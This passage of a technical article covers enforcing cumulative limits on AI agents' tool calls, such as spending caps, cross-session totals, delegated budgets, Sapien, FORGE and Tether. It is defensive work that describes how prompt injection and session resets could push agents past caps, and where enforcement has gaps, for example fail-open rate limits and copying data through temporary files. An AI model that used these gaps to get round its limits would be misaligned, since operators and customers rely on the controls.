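Some limits have a natural key, such as an order number. Brooker (2026) gives the example of an agent that can issue only one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. Total refunds then can't exceed the total price of the orders, whatever a prompt injection does to the agent. But a rule that checks for completed refunds lets two simultaneous refunds through, and one that checks for refund requests blocks a retry after a failure. AgentCore's 24-hour window is also too short for a rule that should apply for the life of an order. The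 refund system can enforce this limit more reliably by accepting each order number only once, though it would need a different rule if customers can return items separately.

### Partial completion and refunds

Some tools do several things in one call. A bill-payment tool might receive five bills of $800 each, pay three and fail on the other two. The bank should confirm $2,400 of its $4,000 reservation and release the remaining $1,600. To do that, it needs to know how much the tool actually paid, which isn't in the agent's request.

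AWS's sample transfer tool returns an `amount` and a `status`, but its budget rule sums the amount in the request. A rule that used the response would also have to check `status`, because AgentCore records a response when the tool returns successfully, and a badly designed tool might report a status of "failed" in a successful return.

Refunds raise the question of whether returned money should restore the budget. In the running example, suppose the payment system reverses the 10:00 transfer at 10:30. The remaining total is $2,000, so the bank may want to allow the transfer at 10:40.

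Recording the reversal as minus $2,000 at 10:30 gives the right answer at 10:40 but the wrong one later. By 11:05 the original transfer has left the window while the negative entry is still in it:

| Entry in the 60 minutes before 11:05 | Reversal as a negative entry | Original transfer cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 transfer | outside the window | cancelled |
| 10:20 transfer | $2,000 | $2,000 |
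| 10:30 reversal | −$2,000 | no separate entry |
| 10:40 transfer | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Proposed 11:05 transfer | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $4,000, allow | $6,000, deny |

The bank should therefore link each reversal to its original transfer and stop counting that transfer. It should accept reports of reversals only from the payment system, since an agent that could report its own reversals could keep resetting its budget. It may also want a separate limit on the number of transfers, including reversed ones, because an agent could otherwise send and reverse the same money all day. AWS's sum rule has no step for reversals, so a reversed transfer still counts until it leaves the window.

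### Amounts that the request doesn't contain

Some quantities aren't known until the tool has run. A bank might let an agent read at most 10,000 customer records an hour, but it usually can't tell from a database query how many rows will come back. If the rule counts only earlier results, an agent that has read 9,500 records can run another query that returns 4,000, bringing the total to 13,500.

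Simultaneous queries make the excess larger. If the cap is $C$, each query can return at most $m$ rows, and $n$ queries can run at once, the total can approach

$$C + nm$$

If three queries of up to 4,000 rows each start together when the count is just below a cap of 10,000, the total can reach about 22,000 rows. If the tool has no maximum result size, the total has no upper bound.

To keep the total within the cap, the enforcement point must require each request to state a maximum and then reserve that amount. An agent with 500 records left could run a query only with a row limit of 500 or less. The tool must enforce that limit, and the enforcement point can release any unused records afterwards.

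The same method works for a budget of language-model tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge. Suppose the budget is 10,000 tokens and each of three simultaneous calls may use up to 4,000. The first two reserve 8,000, so the third has to wait, even if each call would use only 1,200 tokens, or 3,600 in total. A lower maximum per call would allow more calls at once but might cut off some answers.

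Trades have a similar problem, because a request contains an estimated cost and the market sets the final price. AWS's private-bank walkthrough, which HKU SPACE AI Hub republished, requires approval for trades above $25,000 and checks the `cost` in the agent's request. An order for 100 shares quoted at $240 would go through without approval as a $24,000 trade, then cost $25,200 if the price rose to $252. The bank could require a maximum price in every order and check the order's cost at that price against the limit.

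When the tool can't enforce a maximum, the bank can count the results afterwards and block further calls once the limit is reached. Only calls already running can then exceed it. For database records, the enforcement point could also keep results that exceed the limit from reaching the agent, although the query would already have run.

### The price of deciding one call at a time

AgentCore allows only one authorisation request at a time, which makes the sum of requests reliable but slows sessions with many parallel calls. If each decision took 50 milliseconds and an agent proposed 20 calls together, the last decision would come after one second. The tools can still run in parallel once they have permission. A bank should test whether AgentCore makes a second simultaneous request wait or returns an error, because the agent's program has to retry the request if it gets an error.

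A rule that depends on an earlier result causes a longer delay, because the agent has to wait for the earlier call to finish as well as for the policy decision. AWS gives an example in which a balance lookup must finish before a transaction-history lookup, which must finish before a transfer. If each tool takes two seconds, the sequence takes six. Without the rule ordering the two lookups, the agent could run them together and finish in four.

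The lock in the bank's reservation system can also cause delays. If the system locks one record for the whole bank, each customer's calls must wait for decisions on every other customer's calls. A separate lock for each customer avoids this and is enough to enforce a per-customer limit. The system needs to hold the lock only until it has saved the reservation. Holding it until the transfer completed would make reservations unnecessary for calls with a known outcome, but three two-second transfers would then take six seconds instead of about two.

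In its private-bank walkthrough, AWS recommends keeping AgentCore sessions narrow. Fewer calls then wait for one another, but the customer also gets a separate $5,000 budget in each session.

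## Limits across sessions, agents and accounts

The bank's limit applies to each customer, but a Dogwood sum covers only one session. A customer with three open sessions can therefore move $15,000 in an hour under a $5,000 limit. Every total needs a key, the field or fields that determine which events the software adds together. AgentCore uses the session and the caller as its key. The bank could also add up transfers by agent, by customer or by the account that receives the money.

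### The same transfers under three keys

Suppose the customer's 10:40 transfer comes from a new conversation. At 10:50 the customer's partner, who has a separate login and customer number, also sends $2,000 to account A-77. The table shows the total, excluding denied attempts, that each rule would compare with $5,000.

| Transfer of $2,000 to A-77 | Key: session | Key: customer | Key: receiving account |
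|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00, customer C-1042, session 1 | $2,000, allow | $2,000, allow | $2,000, allow |
| 10:20, customer C-1042, session 1 | $4,000, allow | $4,000, allow | $4,000, allow |
| 10:40, customer C-1042, session 2 | $2,000, allow | $6,000, deny | $6,000, deny |
| 10:50, customer C-2077, session 3 | $2,000, allow | $2,000, allow | $6,000, deny |
| Money that moves | $8,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |

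The right key for a transfer cap depends on the risk. A cap per customer limits the damage from a stolen login. A cap per receiving account helps against a fraudster who tricks many customers' agents into paying one account. A cap per agent would add up the transfers of every customer the agent serves, so a $5,000 cap would soon block everybody, but a much higher one could limit the damage from a faulty new version of the agent.

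Written policies often don't say which entity a limit applies to. AWS gives the example "no more than three transfers per hour", which could mean three by one caller or three involving one account.

In Rego, the key is one line of the sum:

```rego
# Keyed to the customer
spent := sum([e.amount |
    some e in recent("60m")
    e.customer == input.customer
])

# Keyed to the receiving account
received := sum([e.amount |
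    some e in recent("60m")
    e.to_account == input.args.to_account
])
```

The key also determines which events the enforcement point must fetch. The bank's original policy didn't need such a line because the enforcement point sent only the customer's own transfers. If it still sent only those at 10:50, the partner's history would be empty, `received` would be zero and the rule would allow the transfer.

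### What a session covers in AgentCore

The application that calls the AgentCore gateway chooses the session identifier and sends it in a request header. A new identifier creates a new session with an empty history. As AWS notes, a temporal rate limit therefore constrains activity within a session, not across all of a caller's sessions. The $60,000 trading cap in AWS's private-bank walkthrough has this weakness. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's copy, the cap blocks further trades only "until a new trajectory begins".

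The model doesn't normally set the header, so a prompt injection can't reset the count just by changing a tool argument. If the agent runs on AgentCore's own runtime, a signed token carries the original identifier through to its tool calls. Whoever controls the program that makes the initial request can still reset the count. A thief with the customer's login can do so by opening new conversations, and a bug that generates a new identifier for each request would leave every rule with an empty history.

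Requests without an identifier should fail. AWS's documentation says they do fail if the engine has a temporal policy, and that the gateway doesn't generate an identifier. The private-bank walkthrough says the gateway does generate one. If the walkthrough were right, a caller could get a fresh budget by leaving out the identifier header. The bank can check which is correct by sending a request without the header.

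AWS recommends one session per conversation for most applications, but the bank could choose differently:

| Session covers | Effect on a $5,000 limit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One request | No earlier transfers ever count | The limit on the total has no effect |
| One task | Each task gets $5,000 | The application has to track where tasks begin and end |
| One conversation | Each conversation gets $5,000 | A new conversation resets the total |
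| One user | All the user's conversations share $5,000 | Unrelated conversations share one history |

For a rule such as ten transfers a day across all of a user's conversations, AWS's session documentation recommends a stable identifier per user. All the conversations then belong to one session, so there are no separate sessions to add up. This is consistent with AWS's post on writing policies from natural language, which says that AWS's policy engine can't enforce ten transfers a day across a customer's concurrent sessions, however the author phrases the rule. With a stable identifier, the limit depends on the application sending the right identifier every time.

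Using one session per user also affects the bank's other rules. If the agent opens a credit file in one conversation, the resulting ban on outside email would apply in the user's other conversations too. An approval from one conversation could permit a transfer in another. Because AgentCore decides one request at a time in each session, requests from simultaneous conversations would have to wait for each other.

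Counters that reset each session suit some purposes well. grith, a product that supervises agents, uses them to detect sudden bursts of risky activity. A burst is short, so a reset does little harm, but a spending limit needs a count that carries over between sessions. grith's *Rate limiting* says that the product's taint marks, a form of information-flow label, do follow a conversation across sessions.

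### What gateway rate limits add

AWS announced rate limits for the AgentCore gateway together with temporal policies. A rate limit can use the caller's identity as its key, so a new session doesn't reset the count. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* explains how to combine keys such as the tool's name and the user identifier from the login token. With both, each of the bank's customers would have a separate count for `transfer_funds`. An administrator also needs to add a catch-all entry, because the limit skips any customer who matches no entry.

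These limits can stop a loop that runs in several sessions at once, but they can't enforce the bank's cap because they count requests, model tokens or open connections and don't add up amounts from a tool's arguments. AWS's *RateConfig* allows only two periods, a second and a minute. A limit of one transfer a minute still permits about 60 an hour, so the bank would have to cap each transfer at $83 to keep the hourly total near $5,000, which would block every transfer in the running example.

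They also fail open. If the rate-limit service is down or the gateway can't determine a key's value, the request goes through. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* therefore warns customers not to rely on rate limits alone as a security boundary. They help control traffic, but a daily or hourly limit on money needs a total that is tracked separately.

### Three ways to get a total across sessions

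One option is a shared counter outside the agent platform. The enforcement point takes the customer number from the login, reads that customer's total from a database and passes it to the policy engine. It has to reserve the amount before running the call, so that two sessions can't spend the same money. A standard Cedar policy could then enforce the limit with no temporal operators:

```cedar
forbid (
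    principal,
    action == Action::"transfer_funds",
    resource
)
unless {
    context has spentLastHour &&
    context.spentLastHour + context.input.amount <= 5000
};
```

The `has` test makes the rule deny the transfer if the total is missing.

The bank could instead look up the total in its ledger, which covers every session and route. The payments team already maintains the ledger, and its entries distinguish completed transfers from reversed ones. But a transfer may be missing from the ledger until it finishes, so two simultaneous lookups can return the same total.

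The limit can also go inside the transfer tool or the payment system behind it. The payment system can check the total and record the transfer in one database transaction, which leaves no gap between the two. But each request must identify the customer and agent that made it. If the gateway connects with one shared credential and sends no other identity, the payment system can limit only the gateway's total.

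| Design | What the total includes | What it can leave out | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter | Calls through every enforcement point that uses the counter, including reserved amounts | Transfers by any other route | The team that runs the agent platform |
| Ledger lookup | Completed transfers by every route | Transfers still running, and actions that involve no money | The payments team, with the platform team maintaining the query |
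| Limit in the tool | Every call to that tool, from any agent | Spending through other tools | The team that owns the tool |

The payment system seems the best place to enforce the $5,000 limit, because no session or gateway can bypass it. But the rule may end up in payment code, where compliance staff can't easily review it. The payment system could avoid this by querying OPA inside the same transaction. A gateway rule would still be useful for refusing calls early and for limits that cover several tools.

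Some commercial products link activity across sessions but may not count it toward a single limit. Arcjet offers quotas and Rego policies for agents and connects their actions across sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents*. The article doesn't specify whether one quota can cover several sessions. A buyer could test this by using up a quota in one session and then making another call in a second session.

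### When agents share a budget

An agent that delegates parts of a task to other agents must share its budget with them, and telling them how much is left doesn't reliably keep them within it. In *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), a planner, an executor and a verifier shared an allowance of 20 command runs. They exceeded it in all five trials, and in four of five when the live count was displayed. When the surrounding software kept the count and refused the 21st command, there were no violations. Five trials of one task are too few to estimate how often agents exceed a shared budget. The enforcement result is less uncertain because the software blocks the extra command whatever the agents decide.

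Suppose the bank's service agent has $5,000 to spend for a customer and delegates to a bill-payment agent and a savings agent. If it gives each a limit of $5,000, they can spend $10,000 between them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a delegation budget whose ceilings can only fall from one agent to the next. It also has infrastructure outside the agents track their accumulated actions. This tracking is essential because limits of $4,000 each would satisfy the falling ceiling but still allow $8,000 in total.

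Some delegation tokens include a budget but don't record how much has been spent. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, defines the amount in its tokens as a ceiling for each token, and the software that checks the token doesn't track cumulative spending. The token alone wouldn't stop an agent with a 50-cent ceiling from making ten 50-cent calls. Under the protocol, the system that runs the agents is responsible for the total.

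*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, takes each sub-agent's limit out of its parent's remaining budget. The bank's agent might give $2,000 to each of its two sub-agents and keep $1,000. The protocol also debits every sub-agent's spending from the parent, so the whole group stays within the original limit.

Subtracting shares correctly is still not enough if an agent stops responding. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a budget of two paid actions, one each for workers A and B:

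1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controller assumes that A has failed and returns its share to the parent.
4. B receives that share and makes another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

Three payments have now used a budget for two, although each allocation looked correct at the time. The remedy extends the reservation method to delegated budgets. When an agent receives a share, that amount leaves its parent's balance, and nobody can reclaim it just because time has passed. Zhu and Wang require the following sum to hold throughout:

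$$
\text{available} + \text{in transit} + \text{reserved} + \text{quarantined} + \text{committed} + \text{forfeited} = \text{issued}
$$

Money in transit is moving from one agent to another. Quarantined money belongs to calls that may have taken effect but are unconfirmed, such as A's payment in step 3. The system commits money when a payment succeeds and forfeits it if nobody can establish what happened. If the bank issues $5,000, of which $3,000 is committed and $1,000 is quarantined, at most $1,000 is available for new transfers.

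The same accounting prevents double counting when several agents contribute to one task. If two agents each pass a reviewer a reference to the same $1,000, the reviewer must not count it as $2,000. Each unit of the budget therefore has exactly one owner, even if several agents hold references to it.

Zhu and Wang prove that their protocol keeps payments within the limit if every payment goes through a gateway that follows the rules. They tested it with a limited formal model and with two processes made to crash at moments likely to cause errors. The tests support the protocol's logic but don't show how it performs in production.

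### Identity along the chain

A customer's total is also correct only if every sub-agent's call includes the customer's identity. If the savings agent logs in under its own name, a counter keyed to customers won't add its transfer to C-1042's total.

AWS describes two ways an agent can get a token for its own calls. It can exchange the customer's token for one that acts on the customer's behalf, so the customer's limits still apply. Or it can get a machine-to-machine token, which identifies only the agent, and AWS then recommends adding a separate limit for the agent. That limit protects the services behind the gateway, but it doesn't track each customer's total, because it counts all customers' transfers together.

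If the bank has limits for both customers and agents, it needs both identities. AgentCore's runtime gives the agent a token that AWS says binds the two. At each hop, the receiving system has to verify the token and record both identities in the event. It must not take the customer number from a message that another agent wrote. Millstone and colleagues say their system can govern a sub-agent's call only if the platform binds that agent's identity to the call.

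### One limit at several sites

Suppose a bank runs a gateway in each of five AWS Regions and wants to cap a business customer's agent transfers at $10,000 in any 60 minutes across all five. AgentCore doesn't continue a session between Regions, so five gateways applying the limit independently could allow $50,000, even if the customer used only one session identifier.

The simplest solution is one database that every site checks before allowing a transfer, so that all decisions use the same total. Distant sites have to wait for a response, and a site that loses its connection must refuse transfers because it has no access to the current total.

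To keep working without a connection, each site needs a share of the limit in advance. If all five start with $2,000, their accounts might look like this later in the hour:

| Site | Share | Spent | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin | $2,000 | $300 | $1,700 |
| Frankfurt | $2,000 | $1,500 | $500 |
| London | $2,000 | $800 | $1,200 |
| Madrid | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Paris | $2,000 | $400 | $1,600 |
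| Total | $10,000 | $3,000 | $7,000 |

A $900 transfer now arrives in Frankfurt. Frankfurt refuses it because only $500 of its share is left, although the other four sites still have $6,500 between them. Large transfers are the most likely to be refused. With equal shares, no site could approve a $2,500 transfer even if the customer had spent nothing.

If the sites are connected, Frankfurt can request $400 of Madrid's share. Madrid lowers its share to $1,600 before Frankfurt raises its own to $2,400, and then the transfer can go ahead. If the message between them is lost, neither site can spend the $400 for the time being, which is inconvenient but safe. The move also needs a unique identifier so that a repeated message doesn't raise Frankfurt's share twice.

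This method works with a sliding window. Let $S_i(t)$ be what site $i$ has allowed in the 60 minutes before time $t$, and $c_i(t)$ its share at that time. If a site gives away only unspent money, then

$$
\sum_i S_i(t) \;\le\; \sum_i c_i(t) \;\le\; 10{,}000
$$

No site exceeds its share, and moving money never increases the sum of the shares. Unspent money includes money that became available again when an old transfer left the window.

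Some unnecessary refusals are unavoidable. Suppose Frankfurt and Madrid lose contact while $500 remains that is assigned to neither. Frankfurt can't tell whether Madrid has just spent the $500, so if both sites may spend it while disconnected, they can exceed the limit. Zhu and Wang use a similar argument to show that a site can safely spend during a network failure only if it already has exclusive use of the money.

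The idea comes from databases. Patrick O'Neil's Escrow Transactional Method (1986) let many transactions change a frequently updated total at the same time by setting aside the quantity each might need. Zhu and Wang credit this method and later "bounded counters", which divide a limit among copies of a database so that the copies can't together exceed it, even when disconnected.

A central database is probably good enough for one customer's transfers, because a customer makes few of them and an agent already takes seconds to decide on each one. Advance shares make more sense for a company-wide budget with constant traffic, or for a site that has to keep working through a network failure.

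### Privacy and shared keys

Calculating a total across sessions requires a longer and more revealing record than calculating one within a single conversation. The bank can reduce the privacy risk by storing only the customer number, amount, time and status in the shared counter, since the total can be calculated without the text of the conversation.

The counter also needs its own deletion schedule. If deleting a conversation erased its transfers from the total, a thief could delete the conversation and transfer another $5,000. The bank should therefore keep each transfer's entry until it leaves the window, even if the conversation is deleted sooner.

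A key that covers several people can reveal what the others have done. When the bank refuses the partner's $2,000 transfer at 10:50, the partner could infer that someone else has recently paid into A-77. The partner could then estimate how much by trying smaller and smaller amounts. Even if the error message is vague, the partner can still see which amounts are refused. The bank could limit repeated attempts or send such transfers to a member of staff.

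Sharing also causes false blocks, where one person's activity uses up another's allowance. In an example from AWS, all users with the "Basic" role share 100 requests a minute, so a single user can lock out the rest. AWS adds a limit of 20 requests per user, and a call must satisfy both limits. This stops one user from taking the group's whole allowance, but five busy users can still exhaust it.

AgentCore applies rate limits before policies, so requests that a policy denies still use up the shared allowance. A group with no permission to use a tool could therefore block people who do have permission. AWS suggests setting the unauthorised group's rate to zero, so the gateway rejects its requests without reducing the shared allowance.

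Receiving accounts need different limits for similar reasons. A cap of $5,000 an hour might suit a private account such as A-77, but an electricity company could reach it within minutes on the day its bills are due. The bank would need a higher cap for established businesses, and someone would have to keep a list of them up to date.

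## Rules about order and data flow

Some of the bank's rules depend on what the agent did earlier rather than how much it spent. Dogwood handles these rules by searching a log of events. That works for the lookup rule, but the ban on emailing outsiders after opening a credit file is harder to enforce well. The agent may copy the file's contents somewhere else first. Researchers have also built engines that store something other than a log, such as a position in a permitted sequence of calls, a graph of which events influenced which, or a label on every file.

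### Automata and permitted sequences

A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and moves between them as events occur. The simplest version of the lookup rule needs two states. The automaton starts in one where the engine denies transfers, and a completed lookup moves it to the other, where the engine allows them. The engine stores only the current state, so a check takes no longer at the end of a long session than at the start.

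Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) used machines of this kind, known as security automata, to work out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program and stopping it. These are the rules that a run breaks at an identifiable moment, such as a rule against making a transfer before any lookup. The monitor can't enforce a rule that the customer must eventually get a receipt, because the program could always send one later.

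A finite automaton can count only by having a separate state for each number. To allow at most three transfers in a session, it needs states for zero, one, two and three transfers, and it denies any transfer proposed in the last of them. A $5,000 limit in whole dollars needs 5,001 states, and the same limit in cents needs 500,001. A sliding window is worse, because the automaton has to remember when each transfer happened. Take the cap of three transfers in five minutes, with times rounded to the second and at most one transfer per second. A straightforward automaton needs a state for every possible set of recent transfer times:

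$$
\binom{300}{0} + \binom{300}{1} + \binom{300}{2} + \binom{300}{3} = 4{,}500{,}251
$$

A finite automaton cannot track a sum that has no upper bound. Suppose a shop requires that total refunds never exceed total sales, and its automaton has 1,000 states. With no refunds so far, total sales could be any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $1,000, which gives 1,001 possible histories. At least two of these must leave the automaton in the same state, say those with sales of $300 and $800. From then on it makes the same decisions for both, although a $500 refund should be allowed after sales of $800 and refused after sales of $300. An automaton with more states has the same problem at larger totals.

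### Sapien's automaton with stored values

An automaton that can also store values avoids this problem. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, build one from a regular expression, a notation that programmers normally use for patterns in text, with tool calls in place of letters. A language model writes a new policy for each task, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. If a customer asks the bank's agent to look up a savings account and move $2,000 into it, the policy might be:

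```
get_account_balance@lookup . transfer_funds(
    amount=2000, to_account=PREDICATE(looked_up))

def looked_up(account):
    return account == lookup.result["account"]
```

The full stop between the two calls means "followed by". `@lookup` stores the first call's arguments and result, and `PREDICATE` names a Python function that tests an argument of the second call. Suppose the agent proposes five calls in this order:

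| Proposed call | Position before the call | Stored account | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer $2,000 to A-77 | Start | none | deny |
| Look up the savings account | Start | none | allow |
| Transfer $2,000 to A-90 | After the lookup | A-77 | deny |
| Transfer $2,000 to A-77 | After the lookup | A-77 | allow |
| Transfer $2,000 to A-77 | End | A-77 | deny |

A denied call leaves the position unchanged. The last transfer fails because the policy has no steps left.

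Other operators let a policy offer a choice between calls, repeat a call, or mix the steps of two subtasks in any order. Mixing can make it unclear which subtask a call belongs to, so Sapien keeps track of several possible assignments. In an example from Tiffany and colleagues, the user asks the agent to forward an invoice from the company Acme and to answer a question from Bob. The agent searches the inbox twice. Either search could belong to either subtask, so Sapien stores both assignments. When the agent forwards a message, the test for an Acme invoice succeeds under only one assignment, and Sapien drops the other.

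Mixing subtasks multiplies their numbers of states, so ten subtasks with three states each would give 59,049 combinations. This is unlikely to matter for a typical request, but a long list of independent errands could produce a very large automaton.

When a step repeats, Sapien stores a list of all its calls, which a predicate can read. One published example uses such a list to check that the agent forwards only emails it has read. In principle, a predicate could also add up the amounts of earlier transfers. But a 60-minute window would need the time of each call, and each policy covers only one task, so the total would reset to zero with the customer's next request. Sapien also moves to the next position only after a call completes, so a program that runs calls in parallel would have to stop two transfers from passing the same step at the same time.

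### How much Sapien prevents

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in simulated settings such as banking and travel, and Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks across 32 applications.

The policies slightly reduced the agents' success. On AgentDojo, agents under Sapien completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks than unrestricted agents, depending on the model. On a 20-task subset of Toolathlon, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 for unrestricted agents. Failures often came from wrong guesses about the data. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury".

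To measure security, the researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and asked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This is stricter than running attacks and counting the successes, because a model that ignores a malicious instruction doesn't improve Sapien's results. The researchers compared Sapien with an allowlist, which names the tools the agent may use for the task but doesn't limit their arguments.

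| Benchmark | Attack cases | Ruled out by the allowlist | Ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The allowlist did well on AgentDojo because many attacks there needed a tool that the user's task didn't. The Toolathlon attacks, which the researchers wrote themselves, used the same tools as the task, so they are a better test of detailed rules. The results don't show how much of the improvement comes from remembering earlier calls, because Sapien also restricts arguments and the allowlist does neither. A stateless policy that restricts arguments would have been a more informative comparison.

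More than 80% of the attacks that remained possible on each benchmark depended on the meaning of content, such as false statements in a file the agent was supposed to write. Sapien can use a second language model to check such content, but the researchers assumed an attacker could fool that model too.

The main practical drawback is the added time. On the full Toolathlon benchmark, Sapien took an average of 148 seconds to write each policy, and the average task took 679 seconds instead of 548. Once a policy was written, each check took less than a millisecond unless it involved a language model. A bank whose agent performs the same few tasks all day would probably do better to write and review the policies once.

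### Datalog over a graph of events

A Sapien policy lists the permitted steps in advance, which is difficult when several agents exchange messages and nobody knows how many there will be. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that instead records which events may have influenced which others. The record is a graph in which each message, tool call and tool result is a point, with an arrow from each event to the later ones that depend on it.

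FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a declarative language that derives new facts from known ones. Unlike Rego, Datalog lets a rule refer to itself, so a short policy can follow a chain of any length. The bank's ban on sending credit-file data to outsiders could look like this:

```
Sensitive(e) :- CreditFileRead(e).
Sensitive(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Sensitive(d).

Deny(a) :- ExternalEmail(a), Sensitive(a).
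```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is sensitive if it returned a credit file or depends on another sensitive event. Suppose the bank's service agent opens a credit file and sends a summary to a mail agent, which then proposes an email to an outside address:

1. The file contents are event 1. The first rule makes event 1 sensitive.
2. The summary is event 2 and depends on event 1, so the second rule makes it sensitive too.
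3. The proposed email is event 3 and depends on event 2, so it is also sensitive.
4. The email has an outside recipient, so the last rule denies it.

If the summary went through five more agents first, the same rules would still deny the email. An email from an unrelated marketing agent would pass, because no arrows connect it to the credit file. A rule that searched one shared log for an earlier credit-file read would block the marketing email too.

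Within a single agent, the graph is much less selective. FORGE can't look inside the language model, so it treats each model output as dependent on every message in the history the model received. Once the credit file is in that history, every later email from the agent counts as sensitive, even one about opening hours.

Functions wrapped around the agent's program add events and arrows to the graph as it runs. Before deciding on an action, FORGE waits until the Datalog engine has received everything the action depends on. This is enough for rules about influence but not for a shared spending limit. If two agents make transfers at the same time, neither transfer depends on the other, so FORGE doesn't have to wait for one to appear in the graph before checking the other. A limit on their total would need a lock or reservations.

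### Time and totals in Datalog

Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that Datalog has no built-in notion of time and that rate limits require "manual bookkeeping over timestamps". They suggest adding temporal operators of the kind that Dogwood already has. Without them, the cap of three transfers in five minutes might look like this, with times in seconds:

```
Recent(a, e) :- Transfer(a), Transfer(e), a != e,
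                Time(a, ta), Time(e, te),
                te <= ta, te > ta - 300.

Deny(a) :- Recent(a, x), Recent(a, y), Recent(a, z),
           x != y, x != z, y != z.
```

The first rule finds other transfers in the last 300 seconds. The second denies a transfer if the first finds three different ones. This works for a cap of three, but a cap of 100 would need 100 variables and a test that every pair differs. Basic Datalog also can't add up amounts. Many Datalog engines, including Soufflé, which FORGE uses, add functions for counting and summing. Whoever writes the policy would still have to define the window by hand, and could make the same mistakes as in Rego.

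### What FORGE's experiments found

Palumbo and colleagues compared agents with and without FORGE in four sets of tests. The agents without it had written instructions or another defence built into the prompt.

| Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which classified data leaked | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Unapproved requests for drug data, in 15 trials | 40 | 0 |
| Airline customer-service tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
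| Retail customer-service tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed when there was no attack | 83.7% | 62.5% |

In the drug-data test, five kinds of agent worked together to assess drug side effects. Each session needed its own approval to query a government database, and FORGE stopped agents from using another session's approval. The system reached the correct answer in all 15 trials with and without FORGE. With FORGE, average running time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, mainly because agents tried to query the database, were denied and then asked for approval.

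The airline results suggest that denials can help an agent finish its task. The gain was concentrated in the 33 of 150 combinations of task and model where FORGE blocked at least one action. The success rate in those combinations rose by 31.1 percentage points. An agent that learns why its call was blocked can correct it, whereas an unrestricted agent may make a change that breaks the airline's rules and so fail the task. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview completed slightly fewer airline tasks with FORGE than without it.

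On AgentDojo, the loss of legitimate work was much larger. The policy in the table, which checks where each important argument came from and whether the user asked for the action, lowered task completion by about 21 percentage points compared with no enforcement. Agents completed far fewer tasks, only 33.2%, under a stricter policy that blocked consequential calls whenever untrusted text was in their context. Sapien's losses on the same benchmark were smaller, but the two results aren't directly comparable because FORGE used an older model, GPT-4o, and applied rules fixed in advance, while Sapien wrote new ones for each task.

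FORGE can also enforce the order of steps in software development. In a case study with Microsoft's Copilot Chat, it blocked an agent from publishing code until security scans had covered every recent edit. A scan run before the last edit didn't count, much as an approval given before the last transfer doesn't count under Dogwood's one-use rule.

With 32 agents running at once in the airline tests, the median check took just 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side. But FORGE tracks only the functions that its developers have connected to it. If the agent's code opens a network connection in some other way, the graph does not record it.

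### Labels that follow the data

An agent with command-line access can copy a credit file without loading its text into the language model. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) handles this by putting information-flow labels on files and network addresses. An information-flow label is a mark that follows data when a program copies it. The labels are ranked, for example Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret from lowest to highest, and combined data gets the highest label among its parts.

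Tether stores a label for each file, a label for the agent's context (everything the model has seen so far) and the agent's current privilege level. Write $\sigma(f)$ for the label of file $f$, $T$ for the label of the context, and $\sqcup$ for "the higher of". The main updates are:

| Action | Update |
|---|---|
| The agent reads file $f$ into its context | $T$ becomes $T \sqcup \sigma(f)$ |
| The agent writes from its context to $f$ | $\sigma(f)$ becomes $\sigma(f) \sqcup T$ |
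| A command copies $f$ to $g$ | $\sigma(g)$ becomes $\sigma(f)$, or the label of $g$'s folder if that is higher |
| A command uploads $f$ | No change |

In the main example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent may upload public files to an outside website but must not send a sensitive inventory there. It runs three commands:

| Command | Label of the report before the command | Decision |
|---|---|---|
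| Upload the report | Public | allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | allow |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | deny |

The first and last commands are identical, but the last one fails because the copy raised the report's label. Copying the inventory through several temporary files doesn't avoid this, because each copy carries the label. The agent can still upload other public files.

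A Dogwood rule could search the log for an earlier copy from the inventory to the report. If the agent copied the data through a temporary file, the rule would have to find two connected copies, and each further copy would need another condition. Sistla and colleagues therefore describe rules over event logs as limited to a fixed number of steps. AgentCore's quota of three temporal operators per policy makes long chains of copies even less practical to check. A simpler Dogwood rule could block all uploads after any contact with the inventory, but it would also block harmless ones.

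Labels can spread too far. In Tether's published design, nothing lowers the label of the agent's context, so after the agent reads a sensitive file, everything it writes from its context becomes at least sensitive, even an unrelated thank-you note. The design could include an action that lowers a label, for example after a human review, but the tested policy had none.

### How Tether infers what a shell command does

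A call to `transfer_funds` states its effect in its arguments. A shell command often doesn't, because `python cleanup.py` could delete a temporary file or upload a database. Tether therefore runs the command before deciding whether to allow it:

1. It creates a temporary layer over the file system, so that changes don't reach the real files.
2. It runs the command and records its system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system to read a file, write one or open a network connection.
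3. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
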